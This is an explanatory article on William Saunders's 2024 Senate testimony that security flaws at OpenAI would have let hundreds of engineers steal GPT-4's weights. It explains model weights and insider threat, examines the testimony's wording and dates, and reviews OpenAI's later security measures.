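# The 2024 Senate testimony that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4

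## What are model weights, and who inside a company can reach them?

William Saunders worked for three years on the technical staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced AI systems, including GPT-4, though he did not say that anyone had done so (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

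GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, which are stored in a set of files, distinguish it from a blank program of the same design. Someone could therefore steal GPT-4 by copying those files, without taking any machines out of a data centre.

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. The model turns input text into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds using its weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every possible next token. One small step might compute 0.8 × a − 0.3 × b + 0.1, where a and b come from the previous step and 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1 are weights. Training determines these values without an engineer choosing any of them. It starts from random values and works through an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly comparing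 the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusting each weight slightly to make the correct token more likely.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, describes two stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. Further training, called fine-tuning, then pushes it towards answers that human raters prefer. Both stages change the weights, so a company that builds one model ends up with several versions of the files.

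### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how attackers might steal weights and how companies might stop them. The study put the computing used to train GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one specialised chip running for a year) and cited a reported training cost of $78 million, compared with nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These are outside estimates, and OpenAI has confirmed none of them. Computing costs also exclude other spending, such as collecting and cleaning data and running the failed experiments that taught the engineers what works.

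OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes model weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". A copy of a file works as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place.

How big is such a file? Take an invented model with 1 trillion parameters, and suppose that the computer uses 2 bytes to store each one:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes.

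That is a lot of data to move over a network, but it fits on a portable drive. A thief may not need all of it. Engineers can round each weight to a coarser value that takes up only 4 bits, or half a byte, which shrinks the invented model to 500 gigabytes. RAND noted that models rounded this way still perform decently. It also warned that for some designs a portion of the weights, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. For the invented model, a quarter of the rounded weights would be 125 gigabytes. RAND therefore advised defenders to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory.

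The same calculation cannot be done for GPT-4, because OpenAI has not published the parameter count. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, the hardware and the amount of training computation, citing competition and safety. RAND placed GPT-4's weights in the terabytes, but its source was an interview with George Hotz of the Tiny Corp, a hardware start-up. The order of magnitude is still plausible. In late 2023 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's rival Anthropic kept the weights of its Claude model in a terabyte-sized file, and that Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect it.

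### What a thief gains, and what is still missing

OpenAI's paying customers never get access to the weights. At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-4 to ChatGPT Plus subscribers with a usage cap, and to developers through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. By default, a developer could process 40,000 tokens and make 200 requests a minute. OpenAI monitors this traffic for abuse.

Someone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model with no usage cap, no monitoring, and no account to suspend. The thief can also train the model further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. With GPT-4, that might have been unnecessary, depending on which version the thief took. OpenAI tested an early version with minimal safety measures and found that the model gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities without such measures.

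Running the model costs far less than training it. RAND cited an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

A thief who has the files still needs hardware, the model's architecture and serving software. A common accelerator chip of 2023 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hypothetical 2-terabyte model would need 25 such chips just to hold its weights, or seven if the weights were rounded to 4 bits. The architecture is the plan that specifies which numbers to multiply together. RAND thought the need for this plan was a weak obstacle, because the structure of the weights may reveal it and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. Serving software spreads the model over many chips and feeds requests through it, and a competent team could write or adapt it.

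OpenAI labelled its launch version of GPT-4 gpt-4-0314 and told developers that newer versions would replace it automatically. A stolen copy of that March version would not have been updated unless the thief had the skill to improve it or a way back into OpenAI's systems to take a newer one.

A rival company or a government could get most of what is on that list fairly easily, but an engineer acting alone probably could not, and would have more reason to sell or publish the files than to run them.

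### Who needs contact with the weights

A model runs only on machines that have its weights, so a company that uses the model can't keep them offline, where a handful of people could look after them. OpenAI said the weights have to be online in two places, the machines that answer customers and the research machines on which staff develop new models, and described both as targets. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) acknowledges the tension between protecting the weights and giving researchers enough access to the underlying systems to be productive.

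Several jobs involve working with the weight files. During training, engineers save the weights at intervals so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash, and each of these checkpoints is a usable, if unfinished, model. Evaluators compare checkpoints, researchers fine-tune the model, and serving engineers load the result onto the machines that handle customer requests. When the model produces nonsense, someone may have to inspect the weights to find out whether the fault lies in them, the code or a chip.

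These people do not all have the same kind of contact, and "access to the model" can mean any of three things.

*Using the model through an interface* means sending it text and getting text back. OpenAI's support and sales departments worked with GPT-4, as did the more than 50 outside experts the company recruited to test it. None of that work requires the weights to leave the server.

*Running code beside the weights* means that a person runs their own program on a machine that holds the weights, and the program reads or alters them there. Fine-tuning works this way, and so does much research into what happens inside a model.

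*Copying the files* means writing the full weights to another place. Few tasks require it. RAND's examples were setting up a new data centre and duplicating a model that is already in service.

In theory, then, hundreds of people might run code beside the weights while only a few are allowed to copy them. The limit on copying is hard to enforce because, on an ordinary computer system, a program that can read a file can also copy it. RAND observed that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) gives its user the full weights. Even a narrower tool can expose them. If a function returns one weight when given its position, anyone who can call it a trillion times can rebuild the invented model.

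RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND itself thought that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights, so a company could in principle let many people use the weights without letting them copy anything. This does not establish whether OpenAI had done so while Saunders worked there.

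Microsoft's engineers are also part of the security problem, because OpenAI built its research systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company and Microsoft, its technology partner. Saunders, however, spoke only of engineers at OpenAI.

### Three ways an insider's access can end in theft

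*Access controls* are the rules and software that decide which people and programs may read, copy or change something. For example, an engineer who evaluates models at an AI company might be allowed to send prompts to a new model but not to open the folder that contains its weights. Whenever the engineer requests a file, software checks the request against the rules.

Now suppose a colleague once backed up the folder to a second server whose settings let every employee read everything on it. That is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software, settings or procedure that lets someone do what the rules forbid. If Dana opens the backup without the permission that the access controls are meant to require, Dana has *bypassed* them, which takes no great skill. RAND listed both wrong settings and extra, less secure copies among the known ways to steal weights.

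Dana has not yet stolen the model. Theft also requires *exfiltration*, which means moving data out of the company's systems without permission. A company may guard one step well and the other poorly.

Dana is an *insider*, a person with legitimate access to a company's systems, such as an employee or contractor. *Insider threat* is the risk that an insider, or someone using an insider's account, steals or damages what the company protects. The term covers three situations that need different remedies.

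An insider may misuse access the company gave them. For example, a serving engineer whose job is to copy weights to a new data centre might make an extra copy, perhaps for a bribe or under blackmail. Every access control would have worked as designed, and the company's mistake, if it made one, would have been trusting this person or too many people.

An insider may get past a control, as Dana did, because a flaw lets them reach files the company never meant to give them.

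An outsider may also use an insider's account, even if the insider is honest. The attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password, or finds one left in a piece of code, and can then do whatever that employee can do.

Saunders spoke of vulnerabilities that would have let engineers "bypass access controls", so his claim was about people who had no permission to copy GPT-4's weights. If OpenAI could show that only 20 people ever had that permission, this would ease concern about those people misusing it, but it would not answer his claim.

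The situations also overlap. A flaw that hundreds of engineers can exploit is open to any outsider who takes over one of their accounts, so it can be dangerous even if all the engineers are honest. RAND similarly noted that measures that reduce the risk from insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them.

### When there was a GPT-4 to steal

OpenAI has said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The company spent the following months testing and fine-tuning the model, and was still running adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023. It released GPT-4 on 14 March, which fits the 0314 in OpenAI's label for that version. *Fortune* reported the release the same day (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*).

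The trained model existed for about seven months before OpenAI released it. Some members of the public used it before then without knowing. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that its new Bing search engine, open to preview users since February, had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Those users could only send it text through Bing. A thief in those seven months would have obtained the files of a model that OpenAI had not yet put on general sale, possibly in one of the versions with few safety measures. Checkpoints from before August 2022 would have had some value, but less.

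GPT-4's weights were still worth stealing after its release in March 2023, because OpenAI let customers use the model through an interface but kept the weights secret.

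## What exactly did William Saunders tell the Senate?

Saunders made his claim about those weights on the afternoon of 17 September 2024, in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. The hearing, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", was the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to the senators' announcement (Publicnow, 2024). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified at an earlier hearing, and Blumenthal now wanted to hear from former insiders at AI companies.

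*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) is a lightly edited text of the session, published on Tech Policy Press, the non-profit outlet that Hendrix edits. Saunders shared the panel with Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's non-profit board from 2021 to 2023, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Nobody testified on OpenAI's behalf. Blumenthal swore in all four witnesses before they spoke. Lying to Congress under oath is a crime, so Saunders's testimony carries more weight than a remark in an interview, but a sworn witness can still be mistaken or vague.

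### His job at OpenAI

Saunders worked on OpenAI's Alignment team, later called the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to help people understand and control AI systems. In *William S's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he worked there from 2021 until he resigned on 15 February 2024. He helped develop a technique in which one language model points out mistakes in another's output. He then worked on using language models to explain features, the internal patterns by which a model represents things, and later managed a team of four that studied those features in context. Before OpenAI, he was a software engineer and machine learning researcher at Google and at Ought, according to *William Saunders*, a staff profile from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

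None of these accounts mentions Saunders having a job in security. People who study the inside of a model run code on research machines all day, and they learn which files they can open. Saunders was therefore probably well placed to know which files he could reach, but less so to know whether copying one would have alerted the security team. A colleague on that team may have told him, or he may have read an internal report, but he did not tell the senators how he knew about the flaws.

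### The sentence about GPT-4

The claim is one sentence of about 40 words in a written statement of about 700. Saunders first said that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work), would be "a valuable target for theft", including by foreign adversaries of the United States. He then said that OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously but that "their internal security was not prioritized", and he gave the sentence about GPT-4 as evidence.

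Saunders spoke of "long periods of time", which means more than one stretch but not his whole time at the company. He was there for three years, so a period of months would certainly count as long, while a few days hardly would. Between these periods, the flaws he knew of were presumably closed because somebody had fixed something or replaced the system that contained it, though he mentioned no such repair.

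Saunders did not specify what kind of "vulnerabilities" he meant. He said that they "would have allowed" theft, but he did not allege that anyone stole a model or opened the files to test whether they could be stolen.

According to Saunders, the people who could have stolen GPT-4 were "me or hundreds of other engineers". The natural reading of "or" is that any one of them could have acted alone, without a second person's approval. Saunders was a capable engineer but not, as far as the record shows, a specialist in breaking into computers, so if he could have exploited the flaws, a thief did not need to be a specialist either. He could learn about his own access from experience, but he did not say how he knew about everyone else's. He might have seen a list of accounts with the same permissions, for example, or just assumed that colleagues in similar jobs could open the same things.

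He said these engineers could "bypass access controls", so OpenAI had controls. His complaint was that they had holes.

"Steal" is a stronger claim than "bypass", because a thief must also get the files off the company's network. Taken literally, Saunders's testimony covers both steps. He may have meant it more loosely, since an engineer who finds the weights readable may well assume that the rest is easy. That assumption may have been right, but this is the part of the claim that an alignment researcher is least qualified to judge. "Steal" could also describe a thief who gets the files out but is arrested a week later.

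Saunders said the engineers could have stolen the company's "most advanced AI systems including GPT-4". He did not use the word "weights", but he almost certainly meant at least those. "Including" implies that there were other models, which he did not name. GPT-4 was the obvious example to give senators because it was famous and a large step up from the model before it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%.

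### "Engineers" or "employees"?

The written statement has "hundreds of other engineers". In the transcript, Saunders said "hundreds of other employees".

The main part of the written statement is headed "Oral Testimony", so it was the script for what Saunders planned to say aloud. He seems to have departed from it in small ways. He wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" but said "speed of deployment", and he wrote of incentives for "rapid development" but said "rapid deployment". The transcript is not reliable word for word, though. In the sentence just before the one about GPT-4, it contains the garbled phrase "publicly took claims to take security seriously" about OpenAI. Still, "engineers" and "employees" do not sound much alike, so it seems more likely that Saunders changed the word than that the transcriber misheard it.

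TechTarget's news report from the time, *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, also uses "employees" in its paraphrase and quotes "speed of deployment" directly. This is weak support for the same conclusion, because the reporter may have used "employees" as a convenient word for staff.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official page for the hearing, *Oversight of AI* (2024), offers the four written statements for download but no transcript, so it doesn't settle exactly what Saunders said aloud. *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Häggström, 2024) linked to a full recording of 2 hours and 13 minutes, which is the source to use for his exact spoken words. For most purposes the written version is safer to quote, because Saunders had time to choose his words and Blumenthal entered the full written statements into the record.

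The difference between "engineers" and "employees" matters a little because OpenAI also employs salespeople, lawyers and support staff, and a flaw that let them reach GPT-4 would have been cruder than one that required an engineer's account and know-how. But "hundreds of employees" could also refer to the same few hundred engineers, and under either wording Saunders did not say that everyone at OpenAI could have stolen the model.

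### What he left out

Saunders gave no dates. He did not say how many flaws there were or what kind, whether he or anyone else reported them, or whether OpenAI fixed them. He did not say whether the company would have noticed a theft, or how he arrived at "hundreds".

Saunders's sentence would be true in both of the following invented cases, though most people would judge the company far more harshly in the first. In the first case, somebody copies GPT-4's weights to a backup folder that every engineer can read, and the folder stays there for five months. An engineer can take the files with one command, and nobody is watching. In the second, a bug in the software that assigns jobs to research machines lets any engineer with an account gain an administrator's powers after several days of careful work. The bug stays open for eight months while the security team, which knows about it, waits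 for a fix and monitors the machines for misuse.

Saunders may have had good reasons to be vague. An opening statement is short, and describing a security flaw in public can help attackers if that flaw, or one like it, still exists. In an open letter on AI risks that he attached to his testimony, Saunders and other current and former staff of AI companies accepted that people who report such concerns "should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily". He also told the senators that OpenAI had presented him with a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned. The claim is still vague, but vagueness alone is not a good reason to think he made it up.

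In the transcript, none of the seven senators who questioned the panel (Blumenthal, Hawley, Durbin, Kennedy, Klobuchar, Padilla and Blackburn) asked about the sentence on GPT-4, though they could have asked for more, in private if necessary. Hawley pressed Toner on what Altman had told the board about safety, Kennedy asked how companies could tell consumers that they were dealing with a machine, and Klobuchar asked about journalism and faked election videos. Blackburn addressed Saunders by name, then moved on to online privacy and put her question to Toner. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended, lists the lawmakers' worries as foreign interference in elections, deepfakes and voice cloning, and the use of AGI in warfare and bioweapons, but does not include theft of models.

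The senators missed a chance to question both Saunders and Toner about the claim. Toner had been on OpenAI's board for most of the time Saunders worked there, so a senator could have asked her whether the board ever heard about such flaws. The committee's page also shows no written answers to later questions. Since nobody tested the claim, the senators' silence doesn't show that they agreed with it.

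### When could it have happened?

Saunders gave no dates, but two known facts narrow them down. He worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 15 February 2024, and he limited the claim to the time "when I was at OpenAI". OpenAI has said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The part of the claim about GPT-4 can therefore apply only to the overlap:

August 2022 to mid-February 2024, or about 18 months.

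About seven of those months came before GPT-4's release and eleven after it. For the other, unnamed systems, the period is his full three years at OpenAI.

The 18 months are the longest that GPT-4 could have been exposed, and Saunders did not say that it was exposed for all of that time. His statement would still be true if one of the "long periods" began in 2021, when the best models were older ones, and ended only a few weeks after GPT-4 was finished. The start of the 18 months is also slightly uncertain, because unfinished checkpoints existed before August 2022.

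Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before the hearing, so he had no first-hand knowledge of its defences in September 2024, and he did not claim any. He predicted that the company "will say that they are improving", but he doubted that it would be ready in time for AGI, which he thought someone could plausibly build in as little as three years.

### Why OpenAI would have put up with it

Blumenthal later asked whether promotions, bonuses and other incentives at the companies rewarded safety. Saunders said that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", and that the company was therefore reluctant to adopt security measures that would make more work for researchers or slow them down.

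A made-up example shows the cost he had in mind. Suppose a new rule requires researchers to get approval before they load a checkpoint. Each approval takes two hours, and each researcher needs three a week. With 100 researchers, that comes to

100 × 3 × 2 = 600 hours of waiting a week.

Some of that time would go to other work, but there would still be a delay, and everyone would complain about it. Nobody would see the benefit, which is that a theft didn't happen. Harris described the same difficulty from his years at Facebook, where an acquaintance avoided safety teams because success there meant only that, with luck, nothing bad had happened, which left nothing to show in a performance review.

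The explanation is plausible, and it fits OpenAI's admission that protecting the weights is in tension with giving researchers the access they need. But Saunders did not name any security measure that OpenAI had considered and rejected, or connect the remark to the security flaws he described in his opening statement. The motive he offered makes it easier to believe that those flaws went unfixed for months, but doesn't prove it.

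Blumenthal read out a post by Jan Leike, a former head of OpenAI's Superalignment team who had been Saunders's manager for much of his time there. Leike had written when he left that the company should spend much more of its effort on security and safety. Saunders said that before OpenAI could handle models with catastrophic risks, it would have to "nail security", so that nobody could steal such a model "before we figure out what they can do".

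He reasoned that a company can fully test a model only once it exists, and by then its weights can be stolen. If testing revealed in month five that a future model was good at designing biological weapons, but someone had copied it in month two, the company would learn of the danger too late to contain the model. The defences therefore have to be in place before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous enough to need them.

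Saunders gave the other answer near the end, when Blumenthal asked whether regulation would hold American companies back against China. "I don't think you can have a lead without being really careful about security", he said. If a foreign government stole a cutting-edge system before its makers understood the danger, he explained, the two countries could end up in "a standoff where they're both afraid of each other using the systems".

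In both answers he was talking about future systems, and OpenAI did not consider GPT-4 one of them. It judged that the model was not vastly better at cyberattacks than earlier ones, and an outside test found that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without human help. Someone who stole GPT-4 would have had a very valuable commercial product and a useful tool for fraud or propaganda. Saunders saw its vulnerability to theft mainly as a sign of how OpenAI might guard more dangerous systems.

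### How strong was the claim?

Saunders said that during certain periods, hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 by exploiting flaws to get past existing controls. He did not say that anyone at the company could have taken it.

Saunders described security flaws at OpenAI that lasted a long time and gave hundreds of people, himself among them, a way to reach the company's most valuable files. His phrase "vulnerabilities that would have allowed" describes an opportunity without specifying how easy it was to take. Every company has flaws, but at most companies only a few experts could exploit them, for a week or two before someone repairs them. If Saunders was right, OpenAI's failure was serious even if exploiting the flaws would have required real effort.

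Some press reports weakened or strengthened the claim. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) quoted Saunders as saying that the vulnerabilities "would have allowed me (...) to bypass access controls". The ellipsis omits his mention of hundreds of other engineers. Without it, the problem appears to be that one man had too much access, which OpenAI could have solved by closing his account. The quotation also ends before Saunders mentions GPT-4.

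TechTarget kept the reference to GPT-4 but dropped the number of engineers, writing that the flaws would have allowed "employees" to steal the systems, which a reader could take to mean all employees. The article also traced the vulnerabilities to OpenAI's habit of prioritising speed of deployment over rigour. Saunders made that remark in an earlier passage about testing, where he feared that a company in a hurry would miss a model's dangerous abilities. He attributed the weak security to the wish to avoid slowing down researchers, which can leave vulnerabilities open even when no product launch is near.

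The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* quotes the sentence almost exactly as Saunders wrote it, including the references to hundreds of engineers and GPT-4. Its introduction is less precise. It reports that he accused OpenAI of neglecting security in favour of rapid development, then illustrates the charge with his warning that developers who skip rigorous testing might miss a dangerous capability. That warning was about safety testing, not theft. None of the three outlets reported that anyone had stolen a model.

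## How did OpenAI respond?

OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly to the claim about GPT-4. A spokesperson may have answered a reporter in a little-noticed article, or the company may have written to the subcommittee. Such a letter would probably appear in the printed record of the hearing.

The Decoder's article on the hearing includes a denial from OpenAI that could be mistaken for a response to the testimony about theft. It reported that OpenAI "rejected the accusations" and said there had been "no shortcuts in our safety process". Those accusations came from a *Washington Post* story that OpenAI had finished its safety tests of GPT-4o, a later model, in just one week.

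OpenAI said a good deal about security in general before and after the hearing. But Saunders's claim was about insiders and, almost certainly, model weights, so only statements or measures that concern both address it directly.

### What senators had already asked

OpenAI had a chance to address the subject in writing eight weeks before Saunders testified. In a letter dated 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators asked Altman twelve questions and requested answers by 13 August (U.S. Senate, 2024). In the fourth, they asked how employees could raise concerns about cybersecurity and whether any had done so. In the fifth, they asked how OpenAI would prevent "malicious actors or foreign adversaries from stealing an AI model". They probably had outsiders in mind, since they attached a *New York Times* story about an outside hacker to that question, but "malicious actors" also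 covers employees who steal.

A yes or no answer to the fourth question would have been useful in September. If Kwon or Altman had written that staff had complained about access to model weights, the company would have left a written record of the problem from before the hearing. If they had said that nobody had ever complained, a senator could have asked Saunders whether he had reported the flaws he knew of.

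Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to NDTV, he renewed a promise to devote 20% of the company's computing resources to safety research, and pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former staff unless the agreement was mutual. He also cited a new safety and security committee, and the company said employees had ways to raise concerns about safety practices. NDTV's report does not mention insider theft or model weights, but it covers only a few of the twelve questions, so Kwon may have answered the one about stolen models elsewhere in his letter.

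None of the five senators was among the seven who questioned Saunders and the other witnesses in September. That may be partly why nobody connected the two.

### The controls OpenAI described in 2024

OpenAI had already written about protecting weights in two posts that spring. In May it proposed six measures to "complement the security controls of today". The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists them, and the first is trusted computing for AI chips. The weights would stay encrypted until a chip that had proved its identity loaded them, so an engineer who copied the file would get only scrambled data. That would be a strong defence against insiders, but it was a plan for the future and doesn't show what protected GPT-4 in 2023.

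The second post, of 5 June 2024, comes closest to answering the substance of the claim, because it describes the controls on OpenAI's research machines at the time. An engineer who wanted to open the storage holding a model's weights had to make a request in AccessManager, a program OpenAI built to manage permissions, and GPT-4 suggested a suitably narrow role. The request then needed what the company calls multi-party approval, a form of two-person authorisation, in which no one can complete a sensitive action without a second person's approval. The permission expired after a set period. The network also blocked traffic to any internet address that was not on an approved list, which limited where an engineer with access could send the files. OpenAI also had systems for detecting intruders and thieves, but it withheld the details.

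These controls cover both insiders and model weights. OpenAI wrote that they reduce "the risk of unauthorized internal access and employee account compromise". If all of them had worked properly from August 2022 to February 2024, hundreds of engineers probably could not have stolen GPT-4.

But OpenAI gave no starting date for any of these controls. The post, which it called a snapshot, dates from almost four months after Saunders resigned. OpenAI may have required multi-party approval for weights since 2021, or it may have introduced the requirement in April 2024. Only the earlier date would count against his testimony, and not decisively, since he spoke of people getting past the controls.

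The system described in the post could also have had the kind of flaw he had in mind. AccessManager's rules could be "stringent or flexible", depending on what they protected, and OpenAI wrote that research sometimes made it vital to allow exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate. One ordinary way for a security hole to appear is that someone grants an exception for an urgent experiment and forgets to withdraw it, though there is no evidence that this happened with GPT-4. OpenAI paid a security consultancy to try to break into its research environment, which is good practice, but did not publish the test's date or findings.

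One statement from 2024 does cover some of the period Saunders described. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the *New York Times*, "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT." The Star carried the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the spending Knight described began well before GPT-4 finished training. His statement doesn't contradict Saunders, because a company can spend money on security for years and still leave serious flaws open.

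### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee had 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards, after which it would make recommendations to the full board. Altman was a member, and Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that Knight, who ran the security that the committee was reviewing, was also a member. It also reported that OpenAI would consult Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

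The results came out on 16 September 2024, the day before the hearing. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo (the chief executive of Quora), Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Paul Nakasone. Altman was no longer a member, as Fortune (2024) reported the next day. The committee also gained the authority to delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

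The announcement came before Saunders testified, so it can't have been a reply to his testimony. A 90-day review that began in late May would have ended in late August, which is enough to explain an announcement in mid-September, though OpenAI may have chosen the date with the hearing in mind.

Nakasone has the background most relevant to theft of any member. He is a retired Army general who led the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare arm, and by early July 2024 he was on both OpenAI's board and the original committee. He would know to ask how many people can copy the weights and how the company would find out if one of them did. There is no public information on whether he asked or what he learned. His appointment is evidence that the board took foreign spying seriously by mid-2024, after Saunders had left.

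The committee's power to delay a release does little to prevent the theft of weights. An engineer could in principle have copied GPT-4's weights on any day of the seven months before its release, and a delay would not have made the files any harder to steal. The committee's wider task of overseeing security during development is more relevant, if its members use it to check the defences before training produces a model worth stealing.

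In the same announcement, OpenAI promised more staff for round-the-clock security operations and "expanded internal information segmentation". Segmentation means limiting each employee to part of the company's information, so this measure is about insiders, although the passage mentions neither them nor the weights. The word "expanded" implies that OpenAI already had some segmentation and wanted more. This weakly supports the view that too many employees could see too much in the summer of 2024, but being able to read a colleague's research notes is very different from being able to copy GPT-4.

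### What changed in 2025

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), written for a summit in Paris, mentions "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect research infrastructure, including unreleased weights. It also repeats Knight's statement about investing years before ChatGPT. OpenAI did not describe the insider safeguards or say when they were introduced.

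A month later, OpenAI published *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), which mentions neither insider threats nor weights. OpenAI raised its top reward for outsiders who report a serious flaw from $20,000 to $100,000, and hired SpecterOps, a security company, to carry out simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Such rewards work best for flaws that outsiders can see, and most outsiders can't see a folder that only OpenAI's engineers can open. The simulated attacks could have been more useful against insider theft if SpecterOps began some of them from an ordinary employee's account, but OpenAI didn't say whether it did.

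OpenAI made its strictest promise about staff in an undated document for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments. It said it would invest in countering dangers including insider threats. It also promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models, and said no one would get access without its direct approval. The promise covers insiders and, by implication, model weights, but it depends on how well OpenAI's software prevents people from bypassing the approval rule.

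In 2025, OpenAI also dismissed some members of its insider risk team, whose job was to keep weights and other secrets from leaving the company. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report by the technology news site The Information. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals to The Information and said that it faced a wider set of threats as it grew. This could have been a cut or a reorganisation that brought in people with other skills. The dismissals show that OpenAI had a team for this problem by 2025. It would be useful to know when the team began work and whether it existed while Saunders was at the company.

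The *Financial Times* published the fullest account of new measures in July 2025, relying on unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* summarise that account.

| Measure | Does it concern insiders? | Does it concern weights? |
|---|---|---|
| "Tenting": only staff with clearance for a project may see its material or discuss it | Yes | Yes, if the project's weights are inside the tent |
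| Internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection | Yes, because it makes files harder to send out | Yes, this is its declared purpose |
| Some systems have no link to outside networks at all | Yes, for the same reason | Probably, though SiliconANGLE mentions only "critical data" |
| Fingerprint checks at sensitive rooms | Yes, for staff without clearance | Only if a thief has to enter the room |
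| Closer vetting of staff | Yes | Indirectly |
| Stricter entry rules at data centres | Partly | Yes, for theft that requires touching the machines |

Tenting is the measure most relevant to Saunders's claim about "hundreds" of engineers, because it limits how many people can reach a model's weights. If 40 people have clearance for a model and the software enforces the limit, a flaw inside the tent exposes the weights only to those 40. OpenAI used tenting for o1, which it developed in 2024, two years after GPT-4, and announced a few days before the hearing. At least one project therefore had this protection before Saunders testified.

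The system was crude at first. "You either had everything or nothing", one person told the *Financial Times*, adding that OpenAI later learned to share some things with people without sharing others. The new secrecy also made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. Saunders believed OpenAI had been trying to avoid these problems, which makes his account of the motive more believable.

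Neither summary of the report attributes the changes to his testimony. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the effort began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation requires only access to those answers, so a company could keep its weights secure and still have its model distilled through its public service. The DeepSeek affair is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI guarded its weights.

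OpenAI denied that any specific incident had prompted the measures. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs". OpenAI was still giving general assurances in November 2026, when it told Reuters that it invests in defences against insiders and keeps model weights out of its main code store (carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026).

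### Does improvement prove anything about the past?

OpenAI had already claimed to be improving the day before Saunders predicted that it would. He deserves no extra credit for the prediction, because nearly every company that faces criticism of its security announces improvements, whether the critics are right or wrong.

OpenAI had good reasons to tighten security in 2024 and 2025 even if its defences had been excellent in 2023. Its models had become more valuable, it had more staff, and US officials were warning technology companies about Chinese spying. The later measures are therefore not an admission that its earlier security was weak.

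A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the improvements tell us. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that Saunders's claim is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that a company with the flaws he described would have a 95% chance of tightening its security by 2025, and a company without them a 90% chance. After learning that OpenAI did tighten its security, the reader should put the probability of the claim at

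(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

It was 0.50 before. The result stays close to the starting point as long as the two kinds of company are about equally likely to improve, which seems right.

Likewise, even if OpenAI kept every weight file offline, behind fingerprint scanners and inside a tent in July 2025, that would be very weak evidence about who could open GPT-4's folder in March 2023.

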